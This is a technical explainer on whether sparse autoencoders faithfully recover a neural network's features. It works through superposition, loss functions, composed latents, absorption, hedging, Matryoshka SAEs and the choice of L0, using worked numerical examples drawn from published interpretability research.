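# Do Sparse Autoencoders Misrepresent a Neural Network's Concepts, and How Can the Gap Be Measured?

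## Sparse autoencoders and what a network's "true features" could mean

A neural network processes an input through a series of layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, which the next layer takes as its input. Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain a network's behaviour from its activations, and the sparse autoencoder (SAE) is one of its main tools. An SAE is a small second network that rewrites each list of activations as a sum of a few directions from a long fixed dictionary. Researchers then look at the inputs for which the SAE uses each direction and label it accordingly, for example as "text in Arabic script".

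Researchers disagree about how accurately the labelled dictionary lists the network's own concepts, and about whether its errors follow from the SAE's design. An accurate list would particularly interest people who want to check AI models for dangerous knowledge or intentions. Part of the disagreement is about what such a list should contain.

### Activations, directions and superposition

A concept often doesn't correspond to a single neuron, which is one entry in the list of activations. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic. They can instead treat the whole list of activations as a point in a space with one dimension per neuron, and look for concepts as directions in that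 space.

The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that activations are sums of feature directions, each scaled by how strongly its feature is present:

$$x \approx \sum_i f_i\, w_i$$

Here $x$ is the activation vector, $w_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, and $f_i$ is its strength on the current input. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) distinguish a strong version of the hypothesis, that all concepts have this form, from a weak version, that only some do. The weak version has good support, since simple linear classifiers can detect many concepts from the activations, and adding a direction to the activations often shifts a model's behaviour in the expected way. The strong version faces counterexamples, including concepts that spread over several interacting subspaces. Barez and colleagues treat the hypothesis as a useful approximation that holds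 in some settings.

Suppose a layer has only two neurons, but the network has to represent three features: the text is French, the text is about cooking, and the text is a list. A plane has room for only two perpendicular directions, but the network can place three directions in it at 120 degrees to each other. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through this arrangement. Each pair of directions has an inner product of −1/2. If the text is French and nothing else, with strength 1, the activation vector is the French direction, and its inner products with the three directions are 1, −1/2 and −1/2. Setting the negative numbers to zero leaves 1, 0 and 0, the correct strengths of the three features, so three features fit into two dimensions.

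The features interfere with each other when they occur together. For a French text about cooking, the three inner products are 1/2, 1/2 and −1, so both features come out at half their strength. If all three features are equally present, their directions cancel and the layer holds the same values as for a text with none of them. The arrangement therefore works only for rare features. If each feature independently occurs on 1% of inputs, only about one in a hundred inputs with any feature will have more than one. If each occurs on half of all inputs, that share rises to more than half.

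In superposition, a network stores more features than it has dimensions by letting feature directions overlap. This would explain polysemantic neurons, which respond to several features, since three features that share two neurons cannot each have their own. But polysemantic neurons do not prove superposition. Shi and colleagues point out that if two perpendicular feature directions are rotated 45 degrees relative to the neurons, both neurons respond to both features even though the directions do not overlap. Barez and colleagues therefore still class superposition in large language models as a hypothesis, and add that methods like the SAE can find interpretable directions even without superposition.

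### How a sparse autoencoder works

If each activation is a sum of a few directions from a large set, one can try to recover those directions from a large sample of activations. Neuroscientists and signal-processing researchers studied this problem, known as sparse dictionary learning, long before anyone applied it to language models. Their methods usually run a separate search for every data point, whereas an SAE uses a single learned layer. Bricken and colleagues preferred the SAE partly because it can handle billions of data points, and partly because they worried that a more powerful search might find features in the activations that the network itself cannot access.

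Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, write the standard version as an encoder followed by a decoder:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big)$$

$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\, z + b_{\text{pre}}$$

ReLU is the function that sets negative numbers to zero. Each entry of $z$ is a latent. Its row in $W_{\text{enc}}$ and its bias in $b_{\text{enc}}$ determine when it fires, and its column in $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the decoder direction it adds to the reconstruction $\hat{x}$. The columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$ together form the dictionary. $b_{\text{pre}}$ is a fixed offset, subtracted at the start and added back at the end. Many papers call latents "features", which assumes that the network has a matching unit.

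Training adjusts all these weights to make the following loss small, on average over a large number of activations:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second, the L1 penalty, is the sum of the latents' activations, and the coefficient $\lambda$ sets its weight. Researchers want a small number of active latents, but that number changes in jumps and has no slope for gradient descent to follow, so they penalize the sum instead.

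The substitute has two drawbacks. An SAE could lower the penalty without becoming sparser by making activations smaller and decoder directions longer, so researchers usually fix the decoder directions at length one. The penalty also pulls each active latent below its proper value, an effect called shrinkage. Three later versions enforce sparsity by other means.

TopK, the version that Gao and colleagues use, keeps the $k$ largest latents on each input and sets the rest to zero. The loss has no L1 penalty, although in practice it includes a small extra term to revive latents that have stopped firing. Every input gets $k$ latents, regardless of how much there is to represent.

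BatchTopK relaxes the fixed limit of $k$ active latents per input. Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, keep the $Bk$ largest latent activations across a batch of $B$ inputs, so $k$ becomes an average. In their experiments, some inputs had a single active latent and others had more than 80. After training, a fixed threshold replaces this selection, so the result for one input does not depend on the others in the batch.

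JumpReLU gives each latent its own learned threshold, setting values below it to zero and leaving values above it unchanged. The loss directly penalises the number of active latents. This count has no useful gradient, so training uses an approximate one.

Limiting how many latents can be active still pushes an SAE towards sparsity. According to *Priors in Time* (2025), TopK behaves like a sparsity penalty with a separate weight for each input, and BatchTopK like one with a single weight for the whole batch. The absence of a sparsity term from a newer SAE's loss is therefore not enough reason to dismiss an argument about what such a penalty favours, though the details may differ.

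Three numbers describe a trained SAE. Its width is the number of latents in the dictionary. Its L0 is the average number of latents active on an input. Its explained variance is the share of the activations' variance that the reconstruction captures:

$$1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \bar{x} \rVert_2^2}$$

where $\bar{x}$ is the mean activation. An SAE that always returned the mean would score 0 and a perfect one would score 1.

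An SAE for the two-neuron example could have three latents, with the three true directions in both its encoder and decoder and all biases set to zero. It would reconstruct every one-feature input exactly, with one active latent. For the French text about cooking, it would activate two latents and return a vector with the right direction but half the right length, so even a dictionary with perfect directions does not guarantee perfect reconstruction. Real SAEs are far larger. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on a layer of 512 neurons, and Gao and colleagues trained one with 16 million latents on activations from GPT-4.

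An SAE can reconstruct activations well even if its dictionary doesn't match the network. Gao and colleagues describe a limiting case in which an infinitely wide SAE with one active latent per input reconstructs every activation perfectly, because it has a latent for every point in the space, but reveals no structure. A dictionary can therefore achieve high explained variance at a low L0 just by covering the activations densely.

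### Three meanings of "true ontology"

We can call a dictionary wrong only if we have a right answer to compare it with. That answer is usually called the network's true ontology, the full set of its features and the relations between them. The phrase has at least three meanings.

A network's "true features" can mean the components that make up its activations, which are the directions $w_i$ and strengths $f_i$ in the sum above. This meaning is closest to what an SAE looks for, since an SAE trains only on activations. The term can also mean the variables that the network's later computation uses. Later layers may ignore some of what is in the activations, and they may treat several components as one quantity. Or it can mean the concepts that people would recognise. Barez and colleagues define a concept as a reusable unit of information that need not have any natural human description, so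 a dictionary could describe the network correctly and still be largely unreadable.

People recognise twelve months of the year, but a network may not represent them as twelve features. Engels and colleagues, whose 2025 work Shi and colleagues review, found that some language models arrange the months in a circle within a two-dimensional part of the activation space. The activations might contain a single two-dimensional feature, position on the circle, or twelve separate one-dimensional features. The second explanation is possible because Prieto and colleagues have since produced a similar circle by compressing twelve correlated features into a layer.

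To test whether the circle affects the answer in two larger models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, Engels and colleagues replaced the circular part of the activations with its value from another prompt. This reproduced most of the effect of replacing the whole layer, so the circle carries information that affects the answer, although they did not claim that the models calculate with it. The smaller GPT-2 also has clean circles, but it answered only 10 of 144 month questions correctly, and they did not test whether its circles affect its output.

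An SAE that returned twelve latents, one for each month, would satisfy a person looking for months. Those latents might or might not match the components, and they would miss the circle if later layers use position on it as a single quantity.

A second case from the same review involves a direction that is prominent in the activations but has very little effect on the model's output. Braun and colleagues found that an ordinary SAE used 593 latents for a cluster around one direction with high variance. When they replaced the values along that direction with values from other inputs, the model's output barely changed beyond the first token (a word or piece of a word). An SAE they had trained to preserve the model's output as well as its later activations used two latents for the same cluster. The 593 latents may well describe the activations fairly, but most of them add little to a description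 of the computation.

The meaning chosen for "true features" also determines what counts as a mistake. If two properties usually occur together in the training text, a network may store them as one feature. An SAE that returns one direction for both will not match a list of the properties in the text, but Shi and colleagues note that it may be describing the network correctly. Bricken and colleagues add that activations reflect both the data and what the network does to the data, and an SAE trained on them mixes the two. SAE training does not use a latent's effect on the network's output, so that effect can serve as a separate check.

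### A working definition of a true feature

Demian Till's *Do sparse autoencoders find “true features”?* (2024) gives a working definition of a true feature as a direction in activation space that meets three conditions. It encodes one reasonably distinct quantity, such as the model's confidence that some concept is present. Switching it on or off changes the output in a reasonably understandable way. It is also atomic, meaning that a mixture of two true features does not automatically count as a third, even if it meets the first two conditions.

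Till presents this as a loose definition, and it draws on all three meanings. The requirement of one distinct quantity leans towards concepts that people can recognise, the causal condition concerns later computation, and atomicity concerns the components of the activations. A unit that meets all three conditions is a strong candidate under any of the meanings. However, some units fail by definition. For example, if the network's own feature for months is a circle, no single direction can be that feature.

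Atomicity is the hardest part to test. Bricken and colleagues trained an SAE with 512 latents, one of which was for the word "the" in mathematical prose. A wider SAE, with 16,384 latents, had separate latents for "the" in writing on machine learning and "the" in writing on abstract algebra and topology. They conjectured that a dictionary of unlimited size would return an idealised set of true features, which a narrower dictionary summarises. On this view, the narrower meanings are the real ones. On Till's reading, the network may instead have one feature for "the" and others for the subject of the text, and the wider SAE may have latents for combinations of these.

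The effects on the network's predictions do not clearly favour Bricken and colleagues. The algebra latent does raise the probability of words such as "quotient" and "subgroup", and the machine-learning latent raises "dataset" and "classifier". But these latents come from a one-layer model, in which the effects of different directions on the output roughly add up, so a sum of a "the" direction and an algebra direction could produce much the same pattern. Till suggests checking whether the direction for a combination is consistently close to a weighted sum of the directions for its parts, which would be evidence that the combinations come from the SAE. This test concerns how the activations are composed. Later layers could still respond to the combination as a unit, which would make it real in the second sense of "true ontology".

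There may also be no true features. Bricken and colleagues left open whether networks are in some fundamental sense composed of features or features are just a convenient description after the fact. But they found similar latents in two networks trained from different random starting points, and took this as a sign that features have some existence beyond a single model.

### Systematic and random error

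Once a target is fixed, a dictionary can miss it in two ways. Random error comes from the sample of activations and the random values at which training starts. It changes from run to run, so researchers can detect it by retraining with a new random seed, and can hope to reduce it with more data. In another experiment that Shi and colleagues review, Leask and colleagues trained two SAEs of width 3,072 with different seeds. For 94% of the latents in the first, the second had a latent with a similar direction (a cosine similarity of at least 0.7).

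Systematic error comes from the objective or the form of the dictionary, and neither more data nor new seeds will remove it. Makelov and colleagues built a simple case, which Shi and colleagues also describe. Its data are points from two round clouds in 100 dimensions, so there are two true features, one per cloud. Makelov and colleagues compared the best possible dictionary of two latents with a randomly constructed dictionary of 1,000. The larger dictionary had the lower total loss (reconstruction error plus sparsity penalty) at every penalty weight they tried up to about 7. They constructed the larger dictionary without using any sample of the data, so more data would not reverse the result.

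The case is artificial. Each cloud spreads out in all 100 dimensions, and two latents cannot reproduce that spread, so a larger dictionary can lower the loss substantially. But the case shows that the standard loss can be lower for a wrong dictionary than for the right one.

For the same reason, agreement between two training runs is weaker evidence than it looks. It is evidence against random error, but both runs minimise the same loss and will tend to share any mistakes that lower it. The systematic errors that researchers have proposed include composed latents, which represent a frequent combination of features; absorption, in which a general latent does not activate where a more specific one has taken over its direction; and hedging, in which an SAE with too few latents blends correlated features into one latent.

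## How a finite feature list and a sparsity penalty can bias what is found

An SAE has a fixed number of latents. If a network has more features than that, some features get no latent of their own, and training tends to leave out those whose absence adds least to the average reconstruction error, usually the rare or weak ones. Separately, the sparsity penalty is higher for two active latents than for one, so a dictionary that uses a single latent for a frequent combination of features can have a lower loss than one that represents each feature separately.

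Neither the finite feature list nor the sparsity penalty depends on how the network uses its features. Their effects interact, because a latent for a combination of features takes a slot that a rare feature could have had, and reducing one bias can make the other worse.

### A composed latent in numbers

In *Do sparse autoencoders find “true features”?*, Till considers a network with three features and an SAE with three latents. Two of the features are common and often occur together, while the third is rare. He argues that the SAE may learn one latent for each common feature and one for their combination, and miss the rare feature. He makes the argument in words and diagrams, but it is easy to quantify.

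Suppose the three features have perpendicular unit directions $e_1$, $e_2$ and $e_3$, and each has strength 1 whenever it is present. Features 1 and 2 occur together on a share $p_{12}$ of inputs, and feature 3 occurs on a share $q$. The loss is the squared error plus $\lambda$ times the L1 penalty, and every decoder direction has unit length. We compare the true dictionary, $\{e_1, e_2, e_3\}$, with a composed one, $\{e_1, e_2, (e_1+e_2)/\sqrt{2}\}$.

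If a latent points exactly along an input of length $s$ and fires with strength $a$, the loss on that input is $(s-a)^2 + \lambda a$. This is smallest at $a = s - \lambda/2$, where it equals $\lambda s - \lambda^2/4$. When features 1 and 2 occur together, the true dictionary needs two latents with $s = 1$, at a total loss of $2\lambda - \lambda^2/2$. The composed dictionary needs one latent with $s = \sqrt{2}$, at a loss of $\sqrt{2}\lambda - \lambda^2/4$. It therefore saves

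$$\lambda(2-\sqrt{2}) - \frac{\lambda^2}{4}$$

on each such input. When feature 3 occurs, the composed dictionary has no latent for it and leaves an error of 1, where the true dictionary has a loss of $\lambda - \lambda^2/4$. The difference is $(1-\lambda/2)^2$. For $\lambda = 0.1$ the losses are:

| Input | True dictionary | Composed dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 or feature 2 alone | 0.0975 | 0.0975 |
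| Features 1 and 2 together | 0.195 | 0.139 |
| Feature 3 alone | 0.0975 | 1 |

Because the directions are perpendicular, the losses simply add up when all three features occur together. The composed dictionary therefore has the lower average loss whenever

$$p_{12}\left[\lambda(2-\sqrt{2}) - \frac{\lambda^2}{4}\right] > q\left(1-\frac{\lambda}{2}\right)^2$$

If features 1 and 2 occur together on 20% of inputs, the composed dictionary has the lower training loss as long as feature 3 occurs on fewer than about 1.2% of inputs. Many concepts in ordinary text are far rarer than that.

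The combined latent doesn't reduce the sparsity penalty if the latents for features 1 and 2 keep firing alongside it. Till points out that the encoder needs negative weights to prevent this. An encoder row along $e_1 - e_2$ gives a positive value when feature 1 occurs alone and zero when both occur, and the combined latent can have a bias low enough that neither feature activates it alone. So an ordinary ReLU encoder can produce exactly the losses in the table.

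Lowering $\lambda$ reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. At $\lambda = 0.01$ the limit for feature 3 falls to about 0.12% of inputs, and it stays above zero for any positive $\lambda$. Lowering $\lambda$ also weakens the pressure towards sparse descriptions, which is the penalty's purpose. Till doubts that any value avoids both problems, partly because Bricken and colleagues tried several and found feature splitting at all of them.

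The comparison shows that a composed dictionary can have a lower loss than the true one, but it doesn't identify the best dictionary overall. Sometimes a third has a lower loss than both. For example, if feature 3 occurs on 1% of inputs, and feature 2 occurs without feature 1 on another 1%, then $\{e_1, (e_1+e_2)/\sqrt{2}, e_3\}$ has the lowest loss of the three. This dictionary has a latent for feature 3 but no separate latent for feature 2.

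### Shrinkage, a bias with a known cure

In the calculation above, shrinkage leaves every active latent $\lambda/2$ below its correct strength, so with $\lambda = 1$, a latent that should fire at 1 fires at 1/2. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) uses this example to introduce the problem.

Rajamanoharan and colleagues' Gated SAE splits the encoder into one part that selects which latents fire and another that estimates how strongly. The L1 penalty applies only to the first part, so it no longer pulls down the estimates. An extra reconstruction term keeps the first part accurate, but adds 50% to the compute for each training step. In tests on models of up to 7 billion parameters, Gated SAEs needed about half as many active latents as ordinary SAEs for comparable reconstruction. Scaling up an ordinary SAE's activations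 after training was not enough, because the penalty had also affected the learned directions.

TopK and JumpReLU SAEs avoid shrinkage too, because neither penalises the size of an activation. But the incentive to learn composed latents remains, because it comes from counting active latents. If each active latent adds $\lambda$ to the loss, whatever its strength, the combined latent lowers the loss by $\lambda$ whenever features 1 and 2 occur together, and leaving out feature 3 raises it by $1-\lambda$ whenever feature 3 occurs. With the same numbers as before, the limit for feature 3 rises from 1.2% to 2.2%. This increase matters little, because a given $\lambda$ does not mean quite the same thing under the two penalties.

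### More latents, and why features split

An obvious remedy is a wider SAE. With a fourth latent, the dictionary in the example could hold all three features, including the rare one it had lost, and the latent for the combination would merely be redundant.

Till observes that this works only if features 1 and 2 always combine in the same proportions. If their relative strengths vary, the fourth latent might go to another mixture of the same two features. Suppose some inputs contain feature 1 at strength 2 and feature 2 at strength 1. At $\lambda = 0.1$, a latent for this mixture reduces the loss by about 0.017 each time the mixture occurs, while a latent for feature 3 reduces it by 0.90 each time feature 3 occurs. The mixture therefore gets the fourth latent if it is more than about 52 times as common as feature 3, compared with 16 times for the original combination. Each further refinement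 reduces the loss by less, which is an argument for a wider autoencoder, but a network with thousands of common features has an enormous number of combinations to refine.

The same mechanism can explain feature splitting, in which several narrow latents replace a broad one as the SAE grows. Take the latents for "the" again. Suppose, as Till does, that the network has separate features for the word, for mathematical prose and for topology. A narrow SAE benefits most from a latent for "the" in mathematical prose, since it covers every branch of mathematics. Only a wider SAE has latents to spare for "the" in mathematical prose about topology. If it uses one latent for the broad combination and one for topology, the L1 penalty on such an input is about $2.41\lambda$, ignoring shrinkage. A single latent for all three reduces this to $1.73\lambda$. Wider SAEs would then learn increasingly specific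 latents even if the network had no features that specific.

The original features may even disappear. Till notes that if the SAE learns enough combinations to cover every context in which "the" occurs, a latent for "the" alone becomes redundant. A researcher would then see hundreds of latents for "the" in particular contexts, as Bricken and colleagues did, and would have to infer the feature those latents share.

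The two-cloud example of Makelov and colleagues already showed that the standard loss can favour splitting a feature that has no finer structure. The evidence from trained language models is less direct. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) reports that features for the first letter of a word split more often in SAEs with a lower L0. This fits the idea that the pressure towards sparsity drives splitting, but it does not show that the narrower latents are wrong. One SAE in the study had separate latents for words starting with a capital "L" and with a small "l", a distinction that could well be useful to a language model. Chanin and colleagues regard such a split as mostly harmless, because a researcher can easily find both latents.

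Till proposes penalising overlap between decoder directions. The extra loss term is the sum of the absolute cosine similarities of all pairs, multiplied by a weight $\mu$. In the three-feature example, the combined latent has a similarity of 0.71 with each of its two parts, so the term adds $1.41\mu$ to the composed dictionary's loss and nothing to the true one's. A $\mu$ of about 0.008 is enough to cancel the composed dictionary's advantage.

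But true features may overlap too. The three features in the earlier two-neuron layer had directions at 120 degrees to each other. Each pair has an absolute similarity of 1/2, so the correct dictionary's penalty is $1.5\mu$, slightly more than that of the composed dictionary in the other example. Superposition makes overlap unavoidable, and related concepts may have similar directions for other reasons. Till suggests penalising strong overlap much more than weak overlap. This would help with overlap from superposition if a layer has many dimensions, but not with features that really are similar.

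The penalty also takes a lot of compute, since the number of pairs of latents grows with the square of the SAE's width. An SAE with 16 million latents has more than 100 trillion pairs.

A reader of the post tried a similar penalty on a one-layer model, using an SAE with 8,192 latents. The reconstruction score fell from 0.846 to 0.828, and L0 went from about 17 to about 18. Till had predicted a much larger loss if true features were not close to perpendicular, so the result is mildly encouraging. But this was a quick trial, and the reader did not check whether the composed latents had disappeared.

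### Absorption of a general feature by a specific one

The third dictionary in the example did well because feature 2 seldom occurred alone. Many concepts likewise occur only with a more general one. The word "short" always starts with S, and a text about elephants is always about animals. Chanin and colleagues call the general feature the parent and the specific one the child, and require that the child never occur without the parent.

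Let $e_1$ be the parent's direction and $e_2$ the child's, again perpendicular and of length one. The parent occurs alone on a share $p_{10}$ of inputs and with the child on a share $p_{11}$. The appendix of *A is for Absorption* considers a family of SAEs with two latents and no biases, in which a number $\delta$ between 0 and 1 sets the degree of absorption:

| | Encoder row | Decoder direction |
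|---|---|---|
| Parent latent | $e_1 - \delta e_2$ | $e_1$ |
| Child latent | $e_2$ | $e_2 + \delta e_1$ |

If the parent occurs alone, the parent latent fires at 1 and the child latent at 0, and the reconstruction is $e_1$. If both features occur, the parent latent fires at $1-\delta$ and the child latent at 1. The reconstruction is then

$$(1-\delta)\,e_1 + (e_2 + \delta e_1) = e_1 + e_2$$

So the reconstruction is perfect for every $\delta$. The average L1 penalty, however, is

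$$p_{11}(2-\delta) + p_{10}$$

which falls steadily as $\delta$ rises. At $\delta = 0$ each latent matches its feature. At $\delta = 1$ the parent latent is silent whenever the child is present, and the child latent adds both directions. The parent latent still has the correct decoder direction, so a researcher who looked only at the dictionary, or only at the inputs on which the latent fires most strongly, would probably not notice the exceptions.

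Chanin and colleagues also trained SAEs on artificial data to see whether they would reach such a solution. The data had four features with perpendicular directions in 50 dimensions. Feature 0 occurred on 25% of inputs and the other three on 5% each. When the features occurred independently, an SAE with four latents recovered them perfectly. We would expect this from the three-feature calculation, because features 0 and 1 occurred together on only 1.25% of inputs, and a latent for that combination would have taken the place of one for a feature four times as common.

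They then made feature 1 occur only when feature 0 did, while still having it occur on 5% of inputs. The trained SAE showed absorption. One latent fired on feature 0 except when feature 1 was present, and another had a decoder direction containing both features. The two features outside the hierarchy were unaffected. For these firing rates, the formula gives an average penalty of 0.30 without absorption and 0.25 with full absorption.

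Part of that reduction in the penalty comes from the length of the child latent's decoder direction, which grows from 1 to 1.41, but researchers usually fix these lengths. If the child's direction is rescaled to length one, the penalty on an input with both features is $1 - \delta + \sqrt{1+\delta^2}$. Absorption then reduces the penalty by less, but it still falls from 2 to 1.41 as $\delta$ increases, and the average for the toy model falls from 0.30 to 0.27.

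Shi and colleagues caution that the derivation covers a single family of SAEs, with perpendicular directions, fixed strengths, decoder directions of unequal length and no biases. It does not prove that the global minimum of the loss involves absorption. For two features and decoder directions of length one, a short argument proves that it does. Latents whose strengths add up to $t$ can produce a vector of length at most $t$, so no dictionary can have a loss below $\lambda s - \lambda^2/4$ on an input of length $s$. The absorbed dictionary reaches this limit on both possible inputs, because each has a latent pointing exactly along it. This works only because there are as many latents as distinct inputs. In a realistic dataset inputs far outnumber latents, and the general question remains open. The training runs are better evidence for that case, since they had more inputs than latents and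 still ended in absorption.

Absorption can also occur without a perfect hierarchy or constant feature strengths, although both make it cleaner. When Chanin and colleagues let the parent's strength vary, its latent fired at 0.22 on inputs where parent and child both had strength 1, and not at all once the parent's strength dropped to 0.75. The weak firing corrects for the child latent, which adds the parent and child directions in a fixed ratio. When the child occurred without the parent 5% of the time, the parent latent fired at 0.67 instead of 1 on inputs with both. They call this partial absorption, and it would be harder to spot than full absorption because the latent responds, but too weakly.

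Replacing the L1 penalty with BatchTopK did not prevent absorption either. That experiment had twelve features and limited the SAE to an average of two active latents per input. Based on the stated firing rates, each input contained an average of 2.14 features, slightly more than the SAE could represent separately. Absorption reduces the average number of latents needed to 1.9, which is within the limit. It lowers the error because the SAE has too few active latents, so whether BatchTopK leads to absorption may depend largely on whether the limit is set too low.

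Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested. Widening an SAE helps with missing features but not with absorption, because a wider SAE has more specific latents that can absorb a general one. The absorption rates they measured rose with width, though one theoretical account predicts that the lost general features return once the SAE is wide enough.

### Hedging when there are too few latents

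A narrow SAE has less room for specific latents, so it should absorb less, but it mixes correlated features together in a latent. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, studied an SAE with a single latent on data with two features. Ideally, the latent would represent one feature and ignore the other. When the features were correlated, it represented a mixture of both.

The cause is the squared error, as a version without any sparsity penalty shows. Let the parent and child be as before, and let the one latent have the same direction of length one in its encoder and decoder, with no biases. If this direction tilts away from $e_1$ towards $e_2$ by an angle $\theta$, the squared error is $\sin^2\theta$ when the parent occurs alone and $1 - \sin 2\theta$ when both occur. The average error is

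$$p_{10}\sin^2\theta + p_{11}(1-\sin 2\theta)$$

which is smallest where

$$\tan 2\theta = \frac{2p_{11}}{p_{10}}$$

The best angle is zero only if the child never occurs. In one of the paper's cases, the parent occurs alone on 30% of inputs and with the child on 10%. The best latent is tilted about 17 degrees from the parent's true direction and has an average squared error of 0.070, compared with 0.100 for a latent along that direction. Spreading the error over both features gives a lower average than representing the parent perfectly and the child not at all, because squaring gives large errors disproportionate weight.

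The formula contains no $\lambda$, so removing the sparsity penalty cannot eliminate hedging. Raising the penalty does not eliminate it in this case either. The child never occurs alone, so including some of its direction does not make a latent fire more often. Chanin and colleagues confirmed this with a trained SAE. In their data, the parent occurred alone on 20% of inputs and with the child on 5%. For these frequencies, the formula gives a child component 0.24 times as large as the parent's, and they measured about a quarter.

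The penalty does help if the features are positively correlated and each can occur alone. A mixed latent then fires on inputs that have only the second feature, which increases the penalty. In this setting, an L1 coefficient of 0.1 removed the mixing and a coefficient of 0.001 did not. With negatively correlated features, the latent acquired a negative component of the second feature, and a stronger penalty again made no difference. With independent features, the latent was correct, but the decoder's fixed offset still took on the direction of the missing feature, at a strength equal to how often that feature occurred.

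Researchers can tell hedging from absorption by examining a latent's encoder and decoder. Hedging mixes a second feature into both. Absorption gives the parent latent a negative component of the child feature in the encoder but leaves its decoder direction correct. Adding latents reduces hedging. When Chanin and colleagues gave their SAE one latent per feature, it correctly learned features that were correlated but not parent and child. When the features were parent and child, the second latent turned hedging into absorption.

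They used the difference to look for hedging in language models, where the true features are unknown. They added 64 latents to a trained SAE, continued training it, and trained an unchanged copy on the same text. If the old latents had been hedging, their decoder directions should lose some of what the new latents now represent. They measured how far the old directions moved along the new ones, minus the amount expected for random directions. On activations from Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, the movement was much larger for SAEs with at most 4,096 latents than for wider ones, but it was above zero even at 65,536. In one test with a single added latent, the new latent responded to style sheet links in web pages. The old latent that lost the most of this direction was for the HTML attribute "rel", which such links use.

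The measure depends on the assumption that old latents move towards or away from new ones only because of hedging. Other changes might also affect it, such as when a composed latent is replaced by its parts. And a latent that mixes two properties is not an error if the network itself stores them as one feature. Neither doubt applies to the artificial data, where the features are known.

### Nested losses

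Bart Bussmann and colleagues designed the Matryoshka SAE in 2025 to prevent absorption. It orders the latents and requires the first few to reconstruct each input on their own, then a larger group that includes them, and so on up to the full dictionary. As Chanin and colleagues write it, leaving out the small term that revives unused latents, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m \in \mathcal{M}} \left( \lVert x - \hat{x}_m \rVert_2^2 + \lambda S_m \right)$$

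Here $\mathcal{M}$ is the set of group sizes, $\hat{x}_m$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ latents, and $S_m$ is their sparsity penalty. Suppose the smallest group contains the parent latent but not the child latent. If the parent latent does not fire when the child feature is present, this group reconstructs nothing on those inputs and the loss rises. To avoid that increase, the parent latent has to fire even when the child feature is present.

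But the smallest group is in effect a narrow SAE, and narrow SAEs hedge. The first latent has to reconstruct inputs that contain the child feature, and it can lower its error by including some of the child's direction. *Feature Hedging* concludes that Matryoshka SAEs reduce absorption but increase hedging.

The paper also suggests balancing absorption against hedging. Absorption adds a negative component of the child to a parent latent's encoder, and hedging adds a positive one, so the right mixture of losses could make them cancel. The authors tested this on a parent with three children, weighting each group's loss separately, with one latent in the smallest group. Giving that group a weight of zero produced ordinary absorption, and training the first latent on that group's loss alone produced hedging. A weight of 0.25 produced almost the correct dictionary.

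The right weight depends on how often each feature occurs and which other features it occurs with, and nobody knows this for a language model. Chanin and colleagues show that a single weight cannot always balance every parent and child, and suggest learning a separate weight for each latent. On Gemma 2 2B, intermediate weights did better than both a plain SAE and an unweighted Matryoshka SAE on several benchmarks, but not all.

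Shi and colleagues raise a more basic objection. Nesting builds in a hierarchy in advance, so a Matryoshka SAE that returns general latents first and specific ones later is not evidence that the network organises its features this way. A researcher would need other evidence to establish the network's own hierarchy.

### Choosing the number of active latents

*Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) argues that L0 has a correct value, and that setting it too high or too low produces wrong latents even if the SAE has enough latents for every feature. Researchers often treat L0 as a matter of preference instead, because a lower value gives shorter descriptions and a higher value gives better reconstructions.

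The paper's simplest test has five features with perpendicular directions, with an average of two present on each input. One feature is positively correlated with the other four. A BatchTopK SAE with five latents and an L0 of 2 learned all five features correctly. An SAE with an L0 of 1.8 started training at the correct solution but moved away from it, and its latents for the other four features each took on some of the direction of the first. When the correlation was negative instead, the added component was negative too. Since training started from the correct solution, the loss itself must have favoured the wrong latents.

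The explanation is similar to the one for hedging. When an input has more features than the SAE may use latents, some features go unrepresented. An active latent can partly compensate by including a little of whatever usually accompanies its own feature. In a language model, nearly every feature is correlated with some others, positively or negatively, so this could affect nearly every latent. For example, a latent for French poetry might have a negative component of Harry Potter because the two rarely occur together.

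A larger test used 50 features, with an average of 11 present in each input. With an L0 of 11, the SAE again recovered all the features. With an L0 of 5, every latent was wrong to some degree, and the latents for common features were the least accurate. With an L0 of 18, the SAE also mixed features, because it could use more latents than it needed and divide each input among them in several ways. Many latents were still correct, however, so setting L0 too high did less damage than setting it too low.

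An SAE built from the true features and limited to an L0 of 5 had a mean squared error of 4.88, whereas the trained SAE with the wrong latents reached 2.73. Researchers usually compare SAE designs by plotting explained variance against L0 and preferring the design with the higher curve. Below the correct L0, a method that found the true features would lose that comparison.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose a score for choosing L0 when the features are unknown, using only the decoder and a batch of activations. Most features are absent on any input, so the activations should have almost no component along most decoder directions. They will have larger components along the directions of latents that mix several features. The score is computed by taking the inner product of every activation in the batch with every decoder direction, sorting the results from high to low, and selecting the value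 at position $nB$, where $B$ is the number of inputs and $n$ is somewhat larger than any plausible L0. With 50 features, the score was lowest at the correct L0 of 11, both for $n = 12$ and for $n = 18$. It was nearly flat just above the correct value, so it detects an L0 that is too low better than one that is slightly too high.

On Gemma 2 2B, classifiers built on a few latents worked best at the same L0 selected using the score. The authors conclude from these results that most commonly used SAEs have too low an L0.

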